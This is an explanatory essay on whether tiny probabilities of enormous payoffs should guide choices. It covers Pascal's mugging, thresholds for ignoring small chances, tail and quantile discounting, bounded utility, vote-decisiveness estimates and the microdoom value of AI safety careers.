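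The diplomat has only one career, and her chance is far smaller than 10%. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for sure and a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation. But if all 8 billion people alive today each took a separate gamble with these odds, the chance that any of them won would be less than 1%. People also couldn't make up for failing to prevent extinction by succeeding later, because it can happen only once.

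A defender can reply that the diplomat's life will contain many other gambles, and that maximising expected value in all of them is a good policy. That's true if the gambles are of roughly similar size, because her good and bad luck will then tend to even out. But if one payoff is millions of times larger than all the others combined, how well the policy turns out depends almost entirely on that one gamble. So the long-run argument gives good support to Karnofsky's grants but very little to the diplomat's career. The case for her career has to rest on concern for each person, or on formal arguments that any rule against taking such gambles is inconsistent or implausible in other ways.

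Wilkinson raises the more technical problem that the expected value of the future may not exist. In a gamble called the Pasadena game, the possible payoffs multiplied by their probabilities are 1, −½, ⅓, −¼ and so on forever, and their total depends on the order in which we add them. He argues that the evidence about humanity's future supports a probability distribution with a similar defect. If so, ordinary expected value theory can't rank any two options. But he also proposes an extension of the theory that restores the comparisons and the case for giving priority to the far future.

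### How fast the chance falls as ambition rises

If the diplomat maximises expected value, she still needs to know whether long shots have more of it. Tarsney asks how quickly the probability of success falls as a project becomes more ambitious. If each life counts equally, saving 100 million people is a million times as good as saving 100. If the project to save 100 million is 100,000 times less likely to succeed, it still has ten times the expected value of the smaller project. If it is 10 million times less likely to succeed, it has a tenth.

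These two cases differ less than they seem to. Going from 100 lives to 100 million takes six tenfold increases. If each increase divides the chance of success by 10, the two projects are equally good bets. The ambitious project is better if each increase divides the chance by about 7, and worse if each divides it by about 15. Nobody can estimate the chance of preventing a nuclear war precisely enough to tell 7 from 15 by thinking about a diplomat's daily work, so we need some other kind of evidence.

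Tarsney offers two pieces of evidence. First, a few individuals, including Borlaug and Zhdanov, may have saved enormous numbers of people, although both probably deserve less credit than their admirers give them. Second, published estimates of the cost-effectiveness of public health and other social programmes generally follow a *heavy-tailed* distribution. This means that programmes many times better than the typical one are rare, but much less rare than they would be if cost-effectiveness varied as people's heights do. Some health programmes do far more than ten times as much good per dollar as a typical one.

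Tarsney claims only that this is at least weak evidence that the chance of success doesn't fall too steeply, and he is right to be cautious. The two kinds of heavy-tailed distribution he mentions have different implications for very ambitious projects. In a *log-normal* distribution, the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Suppose the distribution is log-normal and about one programme in 6 is at least ten times as good as the median. Then about one in 44 is at least a hundred times as good, and one in 740 at least a thousand times. The first tenfold step up from the median divides the share of programmes by about 3, the second by 7, and the third by 17. If we treat these shares as a rough guide to the chance of success, aiming higher is worthwhile for the first two steps but not for the third, where the chance is divided by more than ten while the payoff is only multiplied by ten.

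The other kind is a *power law*, in which every tenfold step divides the share by the same number. If that number is less than 10, aiming higher is worthwhile however small the chance becomes. The two distributions can look similar over the range where researchers have data, but preventing an existential catastrophe is far outside that range. The estimates are also uncertain, and the programmes with the highest estimates are more likely than others to have been overestimated.

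### Successes that are visible only afterwards

Even if extreme successes are fairly common, it may be impossible to tell beforehand which projects will produce them. Suppose that one project in a thousand saves a million people. If all the projects look equally promising at the start, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, worth 1,000 lives in expectation. Because they all share this chance, it is no reason to prefer one to another. A health programme that is sure to save 500 people, and has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million more, is better than a project that has only the chance.

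If history is as accidental as some people think, a long shot may be no more likely than a safer option to produce a very large payoff. That may be a more serious problem for long shots than the smallness of the chance, because a large payoff can make up for a small difference in probability but not for the absence of any difference. Tarsney doubts that extreme successes are quite so unpredictable. He suggests that a career in cancer research or in campaigning for nuclear disarmament is much more likely than most altruistic careers to save millions of people, though still very unlikely. If arms control had a 3 in 1,000 chance of saving a million people and the health programme had a 1 in 1,000 chance, that difference would save 2,000 more lives on average, four times the 500 that the health programme is sure to save. These numbers are invented, and Tarsney's suggestion is a judgement rather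 than a measurement, but it seems reasonable.

Karnofsky's evidence is historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research that led to the Green Revolution, and the philanthropist Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early work on the contraceptive pill, in both cases without a clear reason to expect success. He acknowledges that we may remember these gifts only because they worked, but replies that the pool isn't huge, since each donor would probably have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in the same issue. However, a large foundation funds many projects, and we would need to know how many of the others failed. Karnofsky also says that hits are "probably hard to predict".

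### Long shots that are not worth taking

Someone who maximises expected value should take a long shot only if it beats the best other use of the same money or time, and many will not. If there could be 10¹⁶ future lives, as Bostrom estimates, searching for the remaining large asteroids would save about 0.003 lives per $100. That is a ninth of what bednets save, so even a payoff that large does not justify the search. On the same assumption, pandemic preparedness would save about 1.8 lives per $100, far more than bednets.

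The best alternative to a long shot may be another long shot. If the diplomat could lower the risk of existential catastrophe by 6 in ten million by working on pandemics, and by 2 in ten million by working on nuclear war, then the pandemic job does three times as much expected good, whether the future holds ten billion lives or 10²⁴, provided the two catastrophes would be equally bad. The size of the payoff cancels out, so someone who has already decided to work on existential risk can't defend a poor plan by pointing out how much is at stake.

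Open Philanthropy looks for promising long shots by asking how important a problem is, how little other people are doing about it, and how feasible progress is. Karnofsky is also wary of paying for work that would suit another funder, since that funder might have paid for it a little later or had good reasons to refuse. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a society unsure how to help the far future could instead pay for research into the question or save its money until a better opportunity came along. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) note that the standard argument for longtermism covers only a small set of risks and choices, and gives no general support to other projects just because someone expects their effects to be vast.

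However, this requirement puts no lower limit on the probability. *Tiny probabilities of great value* also describes a Charity Z, which has a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives. Its expected value is ten lives, so a donor who maximises expected value must choose it over saving one person for certain. If there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, such a donor is committed to *fanaticism*, the thesis that any sure good is worse than any chance, however small, of a sufficiently greater good. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively conclude that concerns about fanaticism do not undermine strong longtermism, but they regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

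## The view that very small probabilities should not guide choice

Most people would save one person for certain rather than take Charity Z's 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷. They are not maximising expected value, but it is hard to say what rule they are following instead. The obvious suggestion is that probabilities below a certain size should be ignored. Philosophers have developed this into several rules, which have different implications for the diplomat's choice.

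### Pascal's mugging

Much of the interest in such rules comes from a thought experiment that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky posted on the forum LessWrong in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and says that if he doesn't get it, he will use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill a number of people far too large to write out in ordinary digits.

In Bostrom's 2009 version, the mugger has forgotten his weapon and has to rely on argument. He asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal doubts it. The mugger answers that if there is even one chance in 1,000 that he is honest, a promise to repay 2,000 times the money is worth twice what is in the wallet. Pascal says that such a large repayment is even less likely, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. He finally promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days of life,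 and Pascal hands over the wallet. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) that the mugger can deliver, the promise is worth 100 happy days on average.

One reply is that the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows. Some people apply a "leverage penalty", which makes a claim less likely in proportion to the number of people it would put in one person's power. But this requires extraordinary confidence that the mugger is lying. Someone who maximises expected value would refuse to pay five dollars for a promise to save 10¹⁰⁰⁰ people only if she gave it a probability of around 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ or less. Suppose the mugger then opens a hole in the sky and takes her through it to meet some of the people in danger, and she judges this 10¹⁰⁰ times more likely if he is honest than if he is lying. Her probability would still be only about 10⁻⁹⁰⁰, and she would have to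 conclude that she was hallucinating.

The other reply is to accept that the probability isn't that low and refuse to pay anyway. This needs a different rule of choice.

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) presents a version of Pascal's mugging without magic. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint. He gives Pascal some academic papers, including the one with Bostrom's estimate of ten quadrillion future lives on Earth, and Pascal accepts the figure. The stranger then claims that a secret organisation is about to release a disease that will kill everyone, and that the brewery that makes the beer also develops vaccines. He says the brewery is £2 short on its electricity bill and can't finish a vaccine in time unless it pays. Pascal puts the chance that the plot is real at one in a billion and, if it is, the chance that his £2 would make the difference at one in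 a million. The combined chance is one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵).

With ten quadrillion lives at stake, the pint saves ten in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity is 99% likely to die out from some other cause before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. The mugger accepts this and divides by 100. The pint is still worth a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days, which is a lot for £2. (The mugger says 200 days, but he also puts a life at about 20,000.)

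This version is harder to dismiss because the mugger didn't make up the size of the payoff. He adds that Pascal would face this problem even without a mugger. The route to one supermarket passes an important diplomatic building, so taking it makes Pascal slightly more likely to crash into an envoy who is about to conclude a peace treaty. Pascal replies that he can invent an equally silly story about the other supermarket, whose bright orange packaging might provoke some future leader into a rash decision. The mugger agrees, but points out that the two stories are unlikely to have *exactly* the same probability, and that even a tiny difference matters when so many lives are at stake.

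The diplomat's net change in risk of 2 in ten million is 200 million times the probability that Pascal assigns to the pint paying off. A rule against acting on very small probabilities could therefore excuse Pascal from buying the pint without giving the diplomat any reason to turn down the diplomatic service.

We can compare the rules using only the numbers from the story. The safe bet saves one person for certain. The long shot has a one in a quadrillion chance of saving ten quadrillion people and otherwise saves nobody, so its expected value is ten lives.

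### Ignoring improbable states and outcomes

The oldest rule is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in a 1714 letter to explain why nobody would pay a fortune to play a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected value. More recently, the philosopher Nicholas Smith (2014) has argued that we *may* ignore such probabilities, and Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), that we *should*. With a threshold of one in a million, the long shot's chance of success is treated as zero, so the safe bet has the higher expected value.

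The threshold can apply to outcomes or to states, which are ways the world might be that, together with the person's choice, determine what happens. Either way, a fixed threshold can exclude every possible winner of a raffle. If there are ten million tickets, each with a one in ten million chance of winning, someone who ignores every chance below one in a million would have to assume that no ticket will win. She could instead ignore only the outcomes that are far less probable than the most likely one, or ignore the least probable outcomes until their probabilities add up to a fixed total.

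A harder problem is that the view's recommendations depend on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose one vaccine project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving exactly a million people. A second has the same chance of success, but the number it would save is equally likely to be any whole number from 1,000,000 to 1,000,099. Each of these hundred outcomes has a probability of 1 in 10 million. Someone who ignores outcomes with probabilities below 1 in a million values the first project at ten lives and the second at zero, although the second would save at least as many people if it succeeded. She could group the hundred outcomes as "about a million lives", but she would then need a rule for deciding which outcomes to group.

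The same problem affects the diplomat. She might prevent a war in any one of many crises, and through any one of many conversations in each crisis. If we describe these possibilities in enough detail, each has a negligible probability, even if their total probability is large.

The rule also applies to risks. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek repeats the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs's objection that people who ignore small probabilities will accept terrible gambles for almost no reward. For example, someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million would accept a 1 in 1.1 million chance of ending humanity in return for a penny.

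### Where to put the threshold

In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring probabilities below 1 in 10,000. This was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next 24 hours, and he observed that such men don't worry about it. In the twentieth century, the mathematician Émile Borel proposed a threshold of one in a million for decisions in an individual's life. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands heads 51 times in a row, and he allows that reasonable people may choose others.

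Buffon's threshold is 200 billion times Monton's. The diplomat's chance of being decisive, 3 in ten million, is below Buffon's and Borel's thresholds but 600 million times Monton's. In fact, Monton's threshold is too low even to excuse Pascal from buying the pint, since one in a quadrillion is twice as large. (If Pascal counts only the cases in which humanity also survives everything else, the probability is a hundred times smaller and he can keep his £2. The verdict again depends on how he describes the outcome.)

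Buffon's method has the advantage of starting from how people behave. But a man of 56 may ignore the chance that he will die today because he can do little about it. He would probably pay a penny to remove that chance. The method also gives a lower threshold as medicine improves, because a man of that age in a rich country today is several times less likely to die within a day.

We also need to know whether the threshold applies to single acts or to a series of them. Suppose a driver has a one in ten million chance of dying on each trip unless she wears a seat belt. If she followed Borel's threshold, she would never wear one. But if she makes 50,000 trips in her life without a seat belt, her chance of dying on one of them is about 1 in 200, which she shouldn't ignore. She could apply the threshold to all her trips together, just as a campaigner might apply it to a whole campaign, but then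 the decision depends as much on how acts are grouped as on where the threshold is set.

A sharp threshold also requires precise probabilities. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper defending fanaticism gives this as a practical objection to rejecting fanaticism. With a threshold of one in a million, a 1 in 900,000 chance of saving 10¹⁶ people is worth about 11 billion lives, while a 1 in 1.1 million chance is worth nothing. The diplomat can't estimate her chance nearly that precisely.

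### Ignoring the best and worst cases

*Tail discounting* avoids the problem of dividing outcomes. We order an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore a small share of the probability at each end, say 0.01%. We then maximise expected value over the rest. Dividing one outcome in the top 0.01% into a thousand changes nothing, because only the outcomes' order and total probability matter. The long shot's success is well inside its top 0.01%, so we ignore it and again choose the safe bet.

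But most real long shots don't look like this. Suppose someone can either save 500 people for certain or lower the risk of existential catastrophe from 10% to 9.9999%, a cut of one in a million. If she leaves the risk alone, the worst 10% of her outcomes are catastrophes, and humanity survives in the other 90%. If she cuts it, the boundary between catastrophe and survival moves from the 10th percentile to the 9.9999th. That boundary is far from both ends of the distribution, so ignoring the ends hardly affects the comparison. If survival is worth 10¹⁶ lives, a tail discounter will value the cut at about ten billion lives, as an expected value maximiser does.

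Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, uses cases like this to argue that tail discounting is not the general remedy for fanaticism it appears to be. He compares them with voting, where one vote only slightly raises a candidate's already substantial chance of winning. He thinks that anyone who finds it fanatical to give up a sure good for a tiny chance of a huge one will feel the same about giving it up for a tiny *increase* in a moderate chance of one.

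The baseline risk therefore matters to a tail discounter in a way that it doesn't to someone who maximises expected value. If the total risk of existential catastrophe were only 1 in 20,000, all of it would fall within the worst 0.01%, and she would give no weight even to eliminating it. If the risk is 10%, she has to take a cut of one in a million seriously. She would also hand over her wallet in Thornley's story about God's coin, because heaven and hell each have a probability of about 50%, so neither is in the tails.

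She might try to avoid this conclusion by ranking the differences she could make instead of the ways the world could turn out. Cutting the risk makes no difference in all but one case in a million, so the one success falls in the top 0.01% and she can ignore it. Tarsney replies that we should care about how well things go, not how much of it is due to us. Even if she does rank differences, she may not be able to ignore her effect on the risk. If history is so sensitive that any choice changes who lives later, she has about a 9% chance of preventing a distant catastrophe by accident and about a 9% chance of causing one. Both chances are far too large to ignore, and the one in a million that she adds on purpose is the difference between them.

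### Comparing options percentile by percentile

*Quantile discounting* does dismiss such a small cut in risk. We line up the outcomes of each option from worst to best and compare the two options at each percentile. If the first option is better only over a range of percentiles narrower than some threshold, and the second is better over a wide enough range, we choose the second.

| Percentile of outcomes | If she saves 500 people | If she cuts the risk | Better option |
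| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **0 to 9.9999** | Catastrophe, with 500 more people saved | Catastrophe | Saving 500 |
| **9.9999 to 10** | Catastrophe, with 500 more people saved | Survival | Cutting the risk |
| **10 to 100** | Survival, with 500 more people saved | Survival | Saving 500 |

Suppose a person can either save 500 people or reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by one in a million. Reducing the risk has only a one-in-a-million chance of producing the better outcome. If she ignores probabilities below 1 in 100,000, she should therefore save the 500 people, however much humanity's survival is worth. The initial level of risk makes no difference, because lowering it from 50% to 49.9999% would also have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the better outcome.

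This view is probably closest to what people mean when they say that a chance is too small to bother with. But it still needs a threshold, and the size of the loss doesn't affect the verdict. It can also produce circular preferences, which is a serious objection to any rule of choice.

### A ceiling on utility

*Bounded utility* limits how much large payoffs can count, without changing the probabilities. Each outcome gets a utility, a number for how much it counts in choice, and utilities approach a ceiling as outcomes improve. We then choose the option with the highest expected utility. Standard versions of expected utility theory usually require such a bound.

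As an invented example, let an outcome worth *V* lives have a utility of

*V* ÷ (*V* + 10 billion).

The ceiling on utility is 1, and an outcome worth ten billion lives has a utility of one half. If we apply this to the number of people each option saves, saving one person has a utility of about one in ten billion. Saving ten quadrillion people has a utility of almost 1, but a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of doing so has an expected utility of about one in a quadrillion. Saving one person for certain is better by a factor of about 100,000.

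This result depends on where utility starts to level off. If the halfway point were ten quadrillion lives instead of ten billion, the long shot would be five times better than the safe bet. *Tiny probabilities of great value* points out that a very high ceiling can still lead to choices that seem fanatical.

A more surprising problem appears when we apply the formula to the value of the whole world in the earlier choice between saving 500 people and cutting the risk from 10% to 9.9999%. Suppose the world is worth ten billion lives if the catastrophe happens and 10¹⁶ if it doesn't. The utilities are then 0.5 and 0.999999, so cutting the risk by one in a million raises expected utility by about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

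Saving the 500 people adds almost nothing if humanity survives, because that world is already close to the ceiling. It adds a little if the catastrophe happens, which has only a 10% chance. The total is about 1.25 × 10⁻⁹, so the cut in risk is worth 400 times as much, compared with 20 million times as much without a ceiling. Tarsney gives the same explanation without the numbers. Someone who expects the future to be very good, and whose utility is bounded, will often prefer a tiny cut in the risk of extinction to a sure benefit that will probably go to a world where it adds the least utility.

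The formula also makes her extremely cautious. She would value doubling a future of 10¹⁶ good lives only as much as removing a one in a million risk of catastrophe. Some people will find this reasonable, but it hardly amounts to ignoring small probabilities.

### Ignoring the outlandish

Perhaps the trouble with the mugger's offer is the absurdity of his story rather than its low probability. Kaczmarek compares two offers, assuming that they have the same expected value. In *Mugger*, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension with a magic spell. In *Moonshot*, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children, and she promises to release it in exchange for your pocket change if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would refuse the man but pay the warlord, and he suspects that many people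 would do the same. A probability threshold cannot explain this difference, because the chances are tiny in both cases.

His explanation is that snow in Los Angeles fits our understanding of the world, while magic between dimensions doesn't. He first considers a rule that lets people ignore any possibility that would force them to greatly change that understanding. The problem is that physicists disagree about the basic laws. Suppose someone has built a device in her garage that will destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if a rival theory is true, and she thinks the two theories are equally likely. The destruction of the world is outlandish according to the rival theory, but she obviously shouldn't switch the device on.

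He therefore counts a possibility as outlandish only if the person gives very little total probability to the pictures of the world in which it could happen. She may ignore such possibilities, though he leans towards letting her gamble on them if she wants to. The philosopher Martin Smith makes a similar proposal in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, but Kaczmarek reads him as disagreeing about Moonshot.

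Kaczmarek's criterion handles Bostrom's mugger well but has more difficulty with Balfour's, whose story of a secret plot and a brewery that makes vaccines is strange but breaks no laws of nature. Kaczmarek expects that a mugger who keeps raising the reward will eventually have to claim more than any individual could realistically do. But Balfour's mugger calculates his ten quadrillion lives from the habitable lifetime of the Earth. Pascal could reply that a pint of beer saving humanity is outlandish enough, and the criterion isn't precise enough to settle whether he is right. It also depends on what counts as "very little" probability, so it doesn't eliminate thresholds entirely.

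A related rule, which *Tiny probabilities of great value* calls knowledge-based discounting, is to take for granted whatever you know and then maximise expected utility. Pascal presumably knows that his pint won't save humanity. It is less clear that the diplomat knows she will never prevent a war. If she can know this just because preventing one is very improbable, we need to ask how improbable it has to be.

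### A one in a million chance of averting a catastrophe

Suppose again that someone can either save 500 people for certain or lower the risk of existential catastrophe from 10% to 9.9999%, this time by ordinary means such as diplomacy.

| Rule | Can she ignore the cut in risk? |
| --- | --- |
| **Ignoring improbable states** | Yes, if the threshold is above one in a million, or if she divides the states finely enough |
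| **Ignoring improbable outcomes** | No, if the outcomes are just "catastrophe" and "survival", since both are likely |
| **Tail discounting** | No, because the change is far from both tails |
| **Quantile discounting** | Yes, if the threshold is above one in a million |
| **Bounded utility** | No, on the figures above |
| **Ignoring the outlandish** | No, because diplomats sometimes do prevent wars |

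People who think one in a million is obviously too small a chance to act on therefore get less support from these rules than they might expect. They need to ignore improbable states or use quantile discounting. If they don't want the answer to depend on how they divide up the states, they also need a threshold about two billion times higher than Monton's. Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would be high enough, but it still wouldn't let them dismiss the $500 million campaign for a crisis communications network, since even the superforecasters' figures implied that the campaign would lower the risk of a major nuclear war by about 1 in 8,300.

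## How small is one person's chance?

Some rules for ignoring small probabilities would have us ignore a one in a million chance and others wouldn't, so it matters whether one person's chance is anywhere near that size. People who think it is far smaller usually cite the randomness of history. We can use a simple model to see how much randomness lowers the chance.

### Does randomness make the chance tiny?

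The model is an illustration and doesn't describe how wars really start. It adds up everything that pushes the world towards or away from an existential catastrophe, in units of one person's working life. The predictable part of the total is the margin, *m*, which is positive if humanity is on course to avoid the catastrophe and negative if it isn't. Accidents add a random amount, which follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of *s*, the spread. Humanity avoids the catastrophe if the margin plus the random amount is more than zero.

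One more person adds 1 to the margin. She is decisive only if the total would have fallen short by less than 1 without her, and the probability of that is about

φ(*m*/*s*) ÷ *s*,

where φ is the standard normal density, the height of the standard bell curve at a given distance from its centre. The height is about 0.4 at the centre, 0.24 at one standard deviation and 0.00013 at four. The table gives her chance for two margins and two spreads.

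| | Spread of 10,000 | Spread of 40,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Margin of 0** | 4 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| **Margin of −40,000** | 1.3 in 100 million | 6 in a million |

If the margin is 0, the argument from contingency is right that randomness lowers her chance. Quadrupling the randomness cuts her chance to a quarter.

If the margin is −40,000, the same increase in randomness makes her chance about 450 times larger. With a spread of 10,000, humanity survives only if its luck is at least four standard deviations better than average, so catastrophe is 99.997% certain and one more person almost never changes the outcome. With a spread of 40,000, one standard deviation of good luck is enough, so the outcome is less certain and her effort has some chance of changing it. Her chance would be the same with a margin of +40,000, except that the smaller spread would make safety nearly certain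 instead of catastrophe.

More randomness widens the bell curve, which makes a close result possible when the margin is far from zero. It also flattens the curve, which makes any particular result less likely. The widening matters more until *s* equals the size of *m*, so her chance is highest at that point. (Setting the derivative of the formula with respect to *s* to zero gives *s*² = *m*².) With a margin of −40,000, her chance peaks at 6 in a million, the figure in the table. Ten times as much randomness would lower it to 1 in a million.

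A great deal of randomness makes one person's chance small, but only in proportion to the spread. Once the spread, *s* working lives, is much larger than the margin, her chance is about 0.4 ÷ *s*, so doubling the spread halves it. The spread would have to be more than about 400 million working lives for her chance to be below 1 in a billion.

If the randomness came from 8 billion people who each had an independent influence about as large as hers, most of it would cancel out. The spread would be the square root of 8 billion, or about 90,000, and her chance with a margin of 0 would be about 4 in a million. But some people have far more influence than others, and a new weapon or an economic slump pushes millions of people in the same direction at once. So the true spread is probably larger, though nobody knows by how much.

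The diplomat's invented figures also fit the model. A baseline risk of 1% and a net change in risk of 2 in ten million correspond to a spread of about 130,000 careers like hers. This assumes that her effort adds to the margin rather than subtracting from it, which we can't determine from the model.

### The chance of deciding an election

Voting is the best-studied case of one person adding one unit to a large and uncertain total, but theorists' estimates of the chance that one vote decides an election differ enormously. John Banzhaf's work in the 1960s implies a chance of about 1 in √*n* for an election with *n* voters, or about 1 in 11,000 if 120 million people vote. Jason Brennan's 2011 figure for an American presidential election is about 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹.

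Ord (2023), in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, explains that both numbers come from the same model, which treats every voter as a coin with the same bias. Banzhaf assumed that the coins were perfectly fair, while Brennan assumed a plausible result for a close election, such as 50.5% to 49.5%. Brennan's chance is so small because his model has too little randomness. With 120 million coins, the random variations almost cancel out, and the standard deviation of a candidate's total is only about 5,500 votes. Half a percentage point is 600,000 votes, so a tie is about 110 standard deviations from the expected result.

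Real elections are much less predictable than that. Ord mentions the 1985 election for the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had nearly 2.5 million voters. Control of the house came down to a single vote in one district. If Brennan's model were right, that should not have happened in the lifetime of the universe. If we instead treat every vote share from 40% to 60% as equally likely, since we don't know the expected result, the chance of a tie is about 5 in *n*.

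Ord also gives a minimum for the chance, which needs hardly any data. Suppose the probabilities of the possible vote shares rise to a single peak and then fall. A tie is in the middle, and at least one half of the range does not contain the peak. In that half, the probabilities never fall as we move towards the middle, so a tie is at least as likely as the average result there. If the underdog's chance of winning is *p*, the results in that half have a total probability of at least *p*, and there are about *n*/2 of them. The chance of a tie is therefore at least

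*p* ÷ (*n*/2) = 2*p*/*n*.

If the candidates are evenly matched, this is 1 in *n*. If the underdog has a 10% chance, it is 1 in 5*n*.

Estimates for actual elections use polls. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimates a voter's chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election, as of a week before it. The paper multiplies the probability that the voter's state would be necessary for an electoral college victory by the probability that the state would be tied if it were necessary. The average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance, and voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado had a chance of about 1 in 10 million. In Washington, DC, where the Democrats always win easily, the chance was below 1 in 100 billion.

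A 2016 calculation by a forecaster who publishes as pakremp shows the two steps. New Hampshire had a 4% chance of being necessary and, if it was, a 1 in 40,000 chance of a tie, so a vote there had a 1 in a million chance of being decisive. The calculation uses the threshold model's formula for a tie, but replaces the bell curve with a *t* distribution, which makes big surprises more likely. This matters a lot when the margin is large. In the earlier table, the same *t* distribution would raise 1.3 in 100 million to 70 in 100 million, about fifty times as much. The smallest probabilities in such models depend most on assumptions about rare events.

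In the summer of 2024, Nate Silver's forecast implied that an extra percentage point for Kamala Harris in Pennsylvania, about 68,000 votes, would raise her chance of becoming president by 2 percentage points, or 1 in 3.4 million per vote. A week before the election, another forecaster estimated 1 in 874,000. Even with good data, the two estimates differed by a factor of about four.

Ord's minimum doesn't make every vote valuable. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, notes that the chance of a tie in California is far below 1 in 20 million, even though at most about 20 million people vote there. This is consistent with Ord's formula, because the underdog in California has almost no chance of winning. Gelman also argues that differences between such small chances matter, because a one-in-a-million chance can lead to a different decision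 than a one-in-a-billion chance.

A commenter on Gelman's post raises a different problem. Suppose an intelligence officer discovers the day before an election that foreign agents control the voting machines. Her chance of casting the decisive vote falls from about 1 in 10 million to zero, however close the polls are. The diplomat's chance could also be zero without her knowing it, if the leader she hopes to restrain has already decided to attack.

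Ord's argument would also need changes to give the diplomat a minimum chance. In an election, the result can't be more than half the votes away from a tie. If she knew that no possible outcome was more than a million working lives from the line between catastrophe and safety, and the probabilities had a single peak, then a baseline risk of 1% would give her at least a 1 in 100 million chance. But nobody knows of such a limit for wars or pandemics, and unlike votes, effort doesn't add up by a fixed rule.

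### Sharing out the effect of a whole field

A common way round this is to estimate what everyone working on a problem achieves together and divide by the number of people. To use invented numbers, suppose the baseline risk is 10% and 10,000 people working on the problem remove a tenth of it. Together they lower the risk by one percentage point, so each lowers it by one in a million on average.

Someone deciding whether to join needs to know what one *more* person would achieve. This is usually less than the average, because the first people to work on a problem can take the most promising projects. Suppose every doubling of the workforce removes the same amount of risk. Going from one person to 10,000 takes about 13.3 doublings, so each doubling removes about 0.075 of a percentage point. The next person to join lowers the risk by about 1.1 in ten million, which is a ninth of the average.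 If the total effect instead grew with the square root of the workforce, the next person would achieve half the average.

The threshold model gives a more optimistic result. For 10,000 people to cut the risk from 10% to 9%, the spread would have to be about 170,000, and the last of them would then be almost as likely to be decisive as the first. If humanity were far on the wrong side of the threshold, each new person would achieve more than the one before. So whether returns diminish depends on how quickly good projects run out compared with how quickly the problem gets closer to a solution.

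Replaceability lowers the figure further. If there is a 70% chance that someone equally good would otherwise have done her job, only 30% of the effect is hers, or about 3.3 in 100 million. (The other candidate will presumably do something else instead, which adds a little back if it is useful.)

These corrections can reverse the diplomat's decision. If she counts only people alive today, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe would save 8,000 lives in expectation, sixteen times the 500 she would save in the health job. A chance of 3.3 in 100 million would save about 260, roughly half as many as the health job.

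The assumption that a tenth of the risk can be removed is harder to check than the size of the workforce. In the nuclear survey, the experts' figures implied that a $500 million campaign for a crisis communications network would remove about a fortieth of the risk. If the 10,000 people could remove only that much, every estimate here would be a quarter as large.

### Published estimates

Wiblin (2012), in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, puts a volunteer's chance of swinging an American presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. This fits the estimates for single votes, since if one vote in a close state has a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging the election, a volunteer who persuades 100 extra people to vote there has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Wiblin then guesses that a talented person who devotes her life to averting a major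 global catastrophe is "only an order of magnitude or two" (10 to 100 times) less likely to succeed. Her chance would be between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion.

The diplomat's chance of being decisive, 3 in ten million, is within Wiblin's range. But he gives no derivation for the step from elections to catastrophes, and asks readers who doubt it to accept it for the sake of a short post. A major global catastrophe also need not be existential. (His argument about what a group of 100 people should do doesn't depend on these figures.)

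Gregory Lewis's *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives some useful comparisons, though it doesn't estimate anyone's chance of averting a catastrophe. By Lewis's rough calculation, crossing a British road without looking both ways carries about an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. Perhaps about one building in a million collapses each year. People take precautions against such risks without feeling tricked, so Lewis suggests that probabilities of one in a million or more shouldn't raise worries about Pascal's mugging, but he thinks a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ might.

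Looking both ways takes a few seconds, however, while the diplomat would give up a whole career in public health. Lewis's examples show that a one in a million chance can be worth acting on, but not that it justifies such a large sacrifice. He also argues that we should hope that each person's contribution is small. If only one person's brilliance prevents a disaster, the system has an intolerable weak point, and good safety engineers try to ensure that no such person is needed.

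There are more detailed estimates for careers in AI safety, and some people give them in *microdooms*. One microdoom is a one in a million reduction in the probability of an existential catastrophe. One set of calculations starts from a field of 350 people and an AI risk above 20%, and makes three different assumptions about what those people achieve.

| Returns to more people | Assumed effect of the field | Microdooms per person |
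| --- | --- | --- |
| **Logarithmic** | Growth to 100,000 people would remove 20 percentage points of risk | 49 for the next person |
| **Linear** | Growth to 10,000 people would remove 10 points | 10 for the next person |
| **Very unequal** | The current 350 remove 10 points, with 10% of people producing 90% of the effect | 286 on average, 31 for the median person |

By these calculations, one more professional is worth at least one microdoom, but that result depends on assuming that the field can remove 10 or 20 percentage points of risk. With a more recent count of about 1,100 people in the field, the logarithmic version gives 16 microdooms. It gives 0.8 if growth to 100,000 people would remove only one percentage point.

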